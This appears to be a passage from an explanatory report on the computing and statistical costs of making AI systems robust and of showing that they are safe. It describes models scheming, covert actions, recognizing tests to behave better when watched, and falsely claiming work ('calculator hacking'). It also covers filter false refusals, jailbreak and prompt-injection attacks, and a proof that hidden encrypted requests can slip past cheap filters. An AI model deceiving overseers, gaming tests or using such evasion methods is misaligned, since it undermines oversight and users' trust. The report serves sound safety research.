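That calculation covers only one way of learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a similarly simple kind of data that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments on real images.

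Some of the extra examples can be unlabeled, because a developer can check whether a small alteration changes a model's answer without knowing the right answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used this fact to split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures stability. Training on unlabeled images reduced the stability part of the error and improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

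However, more data won't necessarily close the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on digits, and lowered it when they were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra data can widen that gap.

Model size may be another cost. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit all their training examples, including random errors in the labels. A robust model must do so smoothly, without large jumps in its output between similar inputs. If there are n examples of d numbers each and the model has p parameters, then somewhere its output must change at a rate of at least about

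√(nd/p)

Keeping this rate low takes about nd parameters, d times as many as merely fitting the data takes. For the 60,000 training digits in MNIST, with 784 pixels each, that means roughly 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The factor of d depends on an assumption called isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smoothly varying function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and gets a weaker bound, √(n/p), under which about n parameters could be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later proofs that extend the original result to the error measures commonly used for classifiers. These results don't settle how large a model for real images must be, but the larger MNIST network did better, which is consistent with the idea that robustness requires more parameters.

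### Can computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much robustness more computing could buy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the error under a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is a floor that more computing can't lower. With good synthetic images, the best model size grew as computing to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grew as computing to the power 0.52. A developer with ten times the computing would therefore do best with about three times as many parameters and images.

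The fit showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large and trained on too few images. With the same amount of training compute, a model with 79 million parameters beat the previous record, held by one with 267 million, purely because its settings were better chosen.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% in the long term, and that getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10^21. Reducing the error under attack from that model's 26% to 10% would take at least a hundred million times as much computing. The extrapolation is shaky, and better algorithms could change it, but it shows how little scale alone achieves with current methods.

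Part of the predicted limit on accuracy comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best model. Their average accuracy on the full set of 10,000 was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the alteration had made the original object unrecognizable or produced a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%. The panel was small and drawn from the team itself, but its results suggest that a perfect score on the original test would be meaningless.

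The problem remains unsolved even for small images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats it as open.

### Attackers and defenders of language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran similar experiments on language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified text, for example as spam or not spam. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it.

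Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On movie reviews, an attack succeeded against almost 100% of the smallest model's correct answers and less than 20% of the largest model's. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack successfully than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. One likely reason is that these attacks added text and left the original message intact, so a model could learn to ignore the additions without losing useful information. Training against attacks that disguise a harmful request as a harmless one might well reduce accuracy more.

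Attackers could still make up ground by spending more. Let ρ be the success rate and κ the computing spent on an attack. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success roughly follow a power law:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c·κ^a

The constants c and a depend on the model and the attack. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used 100 times as much computing could raise a success rate of 0.1% to about 1%. Adversarial training increases the amount of computing an attacker needs. In one case, it used 0.001% as much computing as pretraining and reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used a tenth as much computing as the defense.

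Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew as the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker's figure covers a single input. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training, though more computing in total, and their curves were more favorable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it. This projection is based on models much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers had few results on models that write answers instead of classifying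 text.

The defense also has to work against attacks that the developer didn't train on. Robustness carried over well to a weaker attack. It carried over to a slightly different kind of attack in large models but only partly in small ones, and no model reliably resisted a very different kind. Developers therefore also use filters outside the model, which add computation to every request.

### Is there always a prompt that works?

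Experiments cover only the attacks that researchers try. The theorem of Wolf, mentioned earlier, covers all possible prompts, but it depends on assumptions about the model. It treats the probability that a model assigns to a text as a mixture:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The component P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any prompt. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component become

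[α/(1 − α)]·[P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

By Bayes' theorem, a prompt that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the rest of the model increases that component's weight. The distinguishability β measures how much a typical sentence from the bad component does this. On average, each such sentence multiplies the bad component's odds by at least about e^β, so a small initial weight α delays the point at which the bad component dominates but can't prevent it.

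Suppose that each sentence gets a behavior score between −1 and 1, and that the bad component's average score is never above some negative value γ. Wolf proves that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)·[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

The formula gives a length at which such a prompt is guaranteed to exist, though shorter prompts may also work. The table applies the formula with ε = 0.1 and the two ends of Wolf's estimated range for β.

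| Initial weight α | Sentences needed, β = 5 | Sentences needed, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Cutting α tenfold adds 2.3/β sentences to the attack, which is less than half a sentence in either column. Making the bad component a million times rarer therefore forces an attacker to write at most about three more sentences. This logarithmic growth helps the attacker here, while the same kind of growth helps the defender by keeping the number of independent checks small.

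Generating n answers and releasing the best one is just as weak a defense in this framework, because it increases the guaranteed length by only ln(n)/β. Generating 1,000 answers takes 1,000 times the computing and adds at most 1.4 sentences. Placing fixed instructions for good behavior before the user's prompt helps more, since the extra length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. The model's own well-behaved replies in a conversation have a similar effect.

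Wolf conjectures that safety training might even make the attacker's task easier. In Wolf's measurements on Llama 2 models, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one. If training cut α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a trillion but raised β from 4 to 20, the guaranteed length would fall from 2.6 sentences to 1.6, even though the bad behavior became a billion times rarer in ordinary use.

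The theorem requires a model to contain a component that keeps misbehaving after every possible prompt. A nonzero chance of misbehaving is not enough. For example, a model could produce a bad sentence with probability one in a million, whatever came before. The chance of n bad sentences in a row shrinks a millionfold with each added sentence, so it soon falls below any fixed α that a persistently bad component would need. This model therefore has no such component, and no prompt makes it more likely to misbehave. Reliable suppression in this sense would require a model to return to good behavior even after a long stretch of bad text.

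Experiments can test whether real models are closer to the mixture or to this imaginary model. Wolf tested Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model on disagreeable statements, using a second model trained to make such statements as a stand-in for the bad component. A fit to the data predicted that the chat model would switch after about three sentences, and it switched at roughly that point. The test supports the mechanism for one old model and a fairly mild behavior, but it doesn't show that all behaviors, or newer models trained to recover from bad text, follow the same formula. The theorem also doesn't account for filters that check the prompt or the answer.

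### Molecules that confuse the immune system

Some molecules that T cells encounter have evolved under pressure to escape detection, whereas a wrong tRNA doesn't adapt to get past the ribosome. Viruses and cancer cells mutate, and variants that the immune system misses are more likely to survive. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2018) compares adversarial examples with antagonists, molecules that keep a T cell from responding to a foreign molecule that is also present. Other researchers have proposed that HIV escapes T cells in this way.

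Their model is a form of adaptive sorting, the feedback scheme that Cui and Mehta also analyzed. For a mixture of molecules that attach at equal rates, the response is proportional to

T = Σ Lτ^N / Σ Lτ^m

L is the number of molecules of each kind and τ is how long they stay bound. The exponent N is the number of proofreading steps leading to a response, and m is the number leading to the feedback that suppresses it. With only one kind of molecule, L cancels out and the response depends on τ alone. In a mixture, L doesn't cancel out, and weakly binding molecules can reduce the response.

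Suppose a cell meets 100 foreign molecules with τ = 6 and 1,000 weakly binding ones with τ = 0.1. The effect of the weak ones depends strongly on the number of steps.

| Proofreading steps (N, m) | Response to foreign molecules alone | Response to the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 6 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 4, 2 | 36 | 35.9 |

In the first row, the response is the average binding time, and the weak molecules nearly eliminate it. Rademaker and colleagues point out that these molecules act like Tsipras and colleagues' weak clues, since each has little effect but together they overwhelm a reliable signal. Proofreading protects the cell by raising binding times to a power, so short ones count for almost nothing. The last row uses the numbers of steps that best matched experiments on T cells.

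The researchers then tried the same defense on a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Before the network saw an image, they replaced each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with

x^5 / (x^5 + 0.5^5)

This transformation changes a faint gray of 0.2 to 0.01 and a bright 0.9 to 0.95. It filtered out small alterations that had completely fooled the undefended network. The method suits digits because they are bright strokes on a dark background. In most photographs the gray tones carry information, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy.

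Neither defense is complete. The strongest remaining antagonists bind almost long enough to trigger a response themselves. Likewise, large changes to a few pixels could still fool the digit classifier, but the altered digits looked ambiguous to people too, much like Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. Rademaker and colleagues conclude that a cell can't be perfectly robust if it treats all its receptors alike. They also suggest that robustness may have a drawback for T cells, which need some sensitivity to the body's own molecules to survive selection in the thymus, where they mature.

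The immune system as a whole seems to withstand attack fairly well. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025) argues that if it didn't, mutated pathogens would constantly fool it. The paper suggests that T cells benefit from judging molecules largely by a single quantity, how long they stay bound, because this leaves an attacker few ways to mislead the cells. A language model can't simplify its input this much, because the meaning of a request can depend on any of its words.

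## How much computing do checks at run time need?

Checking every exchange with a language model may take only about 1% of the computing that the model uses. Anthropic seems to have got near that figure in 2026 by checking every exchange with a method that needs almost no computing, then using a more demanding one on the few that looked suspicious. Some attacks still get through, and false alarms mostly affect people who work in chemistry, biology and computer security. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also makes it safer in some settings, but this can take much more computing and helps little when the rules are vague.

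### Two classifiers around one model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which uses two language models fine-tuned to score text for harm. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the guarded model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. To train these classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate examples of each.

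The prototype was very hard to beat, but it refused too many requests to be usable. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 people tried, for more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate, and no attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

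An improved version avoided much of that burden. It refused about 1.7% of traffic and also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bounty program, though the testers had not aimed their attacks at it. Without examples of harmless topics, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

The best-known figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Its classifiers, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the system rose by 23.7%.

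The 23.7% is a share of the guarded model's own cost, estimated from Anthropic's prices. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so input made up about 97% of what the classifiers read and took nearly all the added computing. The 0.38 points represent about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could differ by nearly half.

Chemists would notice the filter much more than other users. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real chat requests about chemistry, on top of the 3.6% that Sonnet already refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of safety, which suggests that the small ones were too weak at chemistry.

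### Judging the reply together with the request

Some attacks got past the first version because neither the request nor the reply looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the request. Testers found serious failures about half as often, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the first version because it used a larger model to read replies.

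To reduce this cost, the researchers built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one costs c, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c + p

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the large classifier, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of it (0.33/0.43). The measured saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, mostly because Anthropic had also switched to a newer, more efficient classifier, which by itself cut compute threefold.

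Making the first stage more selective would have saved little more computing. Even if it passed nothing on, running it would still take a third of a unit. The ribosome avoids this problem because its first test, binding, uses no fuel.

The comparison with proofreading is an inference, and it fails in one important respect. A wrong tRNA must pass both tests to cause an error, so the second test makes errors rarer. The cascade's second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, and an exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore reduces false refusals, but it can let through harmful exchanges that the first stage flagged and can't catch any that the first stage missed.

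Suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade as a whole blocks 94% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones. Since the second stage can't catch attacks that the first one misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in their test data.

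### Reusing the model's own work

The next saving came from replacing the small classifier with something that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes text, it produces activations that already carry information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

score = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

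The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an exchange as it unfolds. A harmful exchange may open with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

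On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific content. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe supplied some of the independence that stacked checks need.

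In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier.

### What each percentage is measured against

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the first generation. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

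| Design | Computing, relative to the rebuilt first generation | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

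The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the old filter's computing, whereas the earlier 23.7% was a share of the guarded model's computing. Multiplying them gives about 0.8% of the guarded model's computing. This is a rough estimate, because the rebuilt filter guarded a different model and used somewhat different classifiers from the filter Sharma and colleagues measured.

Refusals also fell by less than the paper suggests. It compares the final system's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the fall was about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. All these rates include correct refusals, so the final system must wrongly refuse less than 0.05% of traffic.

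The failure rates are based on very few failures. If the final system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt first generation, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. The comparison is still imperfect, since Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

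### What still got through

No tester in the bounty program found one attack that made the model behind the cascade answer all eight questions in the required detail. But experts outside the program did find universal attacks, with substantial effort. The final system held up equally well in its own bounty program, over an estimated 1,736 hours. That result is only partly reassuring, because the same kind of test had missed the weakness in the cascade.

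Attackers face a tradeoff too, because disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that could evade the first generation of checks. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

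The software around a classifier can also fail. In the first bounty program, a programming error let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply as harmful. As with von Neumann's voting part, the system can't be more reliable than the component that acts on the classifier's decisions.

### Giving the model time to think

A developer can also use run-time computing to have the model itself reason about a request before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training its o-series models to do this using the company's written safety policies. OpenAI put the relevant policy in front of each training request, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, then removed the policy text before fine-tuning on the records. It then used reinforcement learning with a grader that could read the policies. The trained model recalls the rules, so it doesn't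 have to read them with every request.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. Without such training, reasoning can make models less safe, as Latif and colleagues found when they turned it on in small Qwen3 models.

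In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied only how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. In one set of tests, the models solved mathematics problems and were told to ignore a passage that an attacker controlled. In another, they answered questions from web pages that contained planted instructions. The attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against any of these attacks.

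Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried successful attacks from each level on the other levels. These worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three, so most of this improvement came by the third level.

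Extra reasoning helps a model apply rules but can't determine what they should be, so it did little when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker could usually reword a harmful request until answering it no longer plainly broke OpenAI's policy, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the grader, which counted some permitted answers as harmful.

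Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Some attacks on o1-mini worked by getting it to reason less. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model spent far longer than usual on a problem, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust with longer reasoning, but that the effect reversed if attackers could see the reasoning steps.

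*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that run-time computing adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, so some training against attacks makes later reasoning more useful. This reasoning can take far more computing than a filter. A model that writes 1,800 tokens of reasoning before a 600-token answer generates four times as much text as one that answers immediately. But reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so the extra computing shouldn't all be attributed to safety.

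### What a cheap filter can't catch

A filter is useful only if it takes much less computing than the model it guards, but then the model can do calculations that the filter can't reproduce. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no significantly faster filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

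The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the remainder when a number r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who knows only these numbers has to start from 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder on division by 77 at each step. Someone who also knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, t is huge and n is too large for anyone to factor. Cryptographers believe that using more computers at once can't speed up the repeated squaring.

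In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving such a puzzle. Encrypted text looks random, and a program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices between words. The attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted request to determine those choices, so the resulting prompt looks like any other. The guarded model has time to extract the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the hidden request.

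Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real systems. Time-lock puzzles must exist, harmless prompts must be varied enough to hide a message in, and the filter must have no access to the model's internals while it runs. Most importantly, the proof constructs a special model that decodes and obeys such messages. Ball and colleagues accept that this model may be contrived, but note that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to real thefts. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that an external filter that needs little computing works for every model, but it does not imply that such filters work badly for the models people use.

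The theorem also leaves several defenses open. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, though a developer who trusted such a filter might as well use it in place of the model. Probes fall outside the theorem because they read the model's internals. The model must decode the message before obeying it, so a probe might detect it.

Checking the reply can also work if harm is easy to recognize once it is written down. Ball and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail when harm is hard to recognize, as in a business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out. Instructions for making a known poison are much easier to recognize, which may help explain why filters do fairly well on weapons.

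### When a weaker model answers instead

A filter's false alarms do less damage if flagged requests still get an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, unless the user preferred to have them blocked.

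Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of a biologist's problems, the weaker one solves 65%, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of the biologist's requests. The biologist's success rate falls to 72% if the system refuses the flagged requests, but only to 78.5% if it reroutes them to the weaker model. Because false alarms do less harm with rerouting, a developer can set a stricter threshold.

Anthropic set strict safeguards for Fable 5. According to its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, it tuned them first for robustness, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. The safeguards covered laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in general, and *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows Claude switching to a weaker model after basic questions about cancer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*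 links this caution to Fable's hacking ability, which without safeguards would equal that of Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the biology filter was so broad. A precise filter takes time to develop, and waiting for one would have delayed the release for everybody. Anthropic therefore launched with a very broad filter and refined it later. Biologists got worse service for a while so that other users could have the new model sooner.

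The earlier figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is only an upper limit on false alarms. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Anthropic's weapons filter, because it counts whole sessions. If the filter had a 0.05% chance of flagging each exchange, it would interrupt about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges.

More specific rates are scarce. Anthropic says on a support page that, as of September 2026, its false-alarm rates were lowest for biology, copying the model and research on advanced language models, which implies a higher rate for hacking. To discourage coordinated attacks, it charges for requests that the filters block in those three categories even if the model has written nothing, so some users pay for wrongly blocked requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test using harmless exam questions, cautions that any measured rate may soon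 be outdated because Anthropic can retune the filter without changing the model.

Telling users about a filter may increase false alarms. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against some uses of Fable 5 in AI research, then decided to make them visible. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It still called hiding them the wrong choice, because users should know when a safeguard affects their work.

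Rerouting also makes a model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model had produced an answer.

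## What does it cost to show that a behavior is rare?

Showing that a behavior is rare can take more work than making it rare. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many test cases, and if the grader errs 1% of the time, its mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Researchers can now estimate the rates of some rare failures from far fewer cases, but the estimates hold only for the kind of use they sampled. Recent models also often recognize when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

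### Three million clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

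After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million such trials. Drug companies use the same calculation for side effects that nobody had during a clinical trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety.

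A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. For example, Anthropic's final weapons filter had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts against it, which rules out only failure rates above 24 per million, even if the attempts were independent.

The rule also applies to each group of users separately. If only 3,000 of three million test requests resemble requests from nurses, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate for nurses is below 1 in 1,000.

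If producing and grading a short answer costs one cent, three million trials cost $30,000. Three million agent tasks at $5 each cost $15 million, and showing that the behavior is ten times rarer would cost $150 million. Adding an independent check might make it that much rarer for very little money.

Measuring a rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials.

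### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read three million answers, so developers usually have another language model grade them. Suppose it flags a share t of real failures and a share f of good answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that to certify a failure rate below α, a developer must show that the grader's long-run flag rate is below

f + (t − f)·α

With t = 99%, f = 1% and α = one in a million, this limit is 1.000098%. A model that never failed would have a flag rate of 1%, so the claim depends on a difference of about one in a million. In three million trials, the grader would wrongly flag about 30,000 answers, and chance would typically shift that number by about 170, so three real failures would not be noticeable.

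Subtracting the expected false flags doesn't help unless the developer knows the false-flag rate, f, very precisely. Feng and colleagues estimate f from human-labeled answers. Getting the standard error of a 1% rate down to one in a million would take about ten billion human labels. Their main comparison was far less demanding, with a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels.

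It is more practical to have people review all 30,000 flags, but they must also be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed one flag in 10,000, they would add three false failures, as many as a true rate of one in a million would produce.

Reviewing flags can't reveal the failures that the grader misses. If the grader catches a share t of failures at random, the bound after n trials without a confirmed failure is 3/(tn). Missed failures barely change the bound at t = 99%, but *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of customer transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. At t = 20%, a bound of one in a million would take 15 million trials. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so the true failure rate there can't be calculated from its flags.

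A grader's misses may not be random either. If a grader never recognizes a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a grader may err more on risky or widely seen content, so error rates measured on a convenient sample can be misleading.

### Training against covert misconduct

Grading is even harder when the behavior involves hiding something. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers used a measurable proxy for scheming, counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

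Researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to refuse and report the problem if it couldn't comply. To test whether the training generalized to new situations, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people had built these independently of the training tasks, using different methods.

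The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained. In separate conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The measure of deception there was different and included cases such as a model falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

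Some of the thirtyfold cut may reflect better recognition of tests, which could explain part of the difference. The trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Removing such thoughts from the reasoning increased covert actions, and inserting them reduced covert actions. OpenAI points out that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

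An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognize tests could distort the measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of the cases it believes are tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognizes 98% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.4%. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, it will misbehave in about 9.5% of real use. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

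### Making tests look like real use

OpenAI has since tried to avoid the problem by building tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automatic grader to count misbehavior in these replies, and after release they compared their forecasts with how the model actually behaved.

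The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It often recognized the conventional tests from obvious cues, such as an exam-style question. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. These results measure what the model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices while working.

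When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of misbehavior that older tests with difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

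The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the simulated software didn't match the real system. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations.

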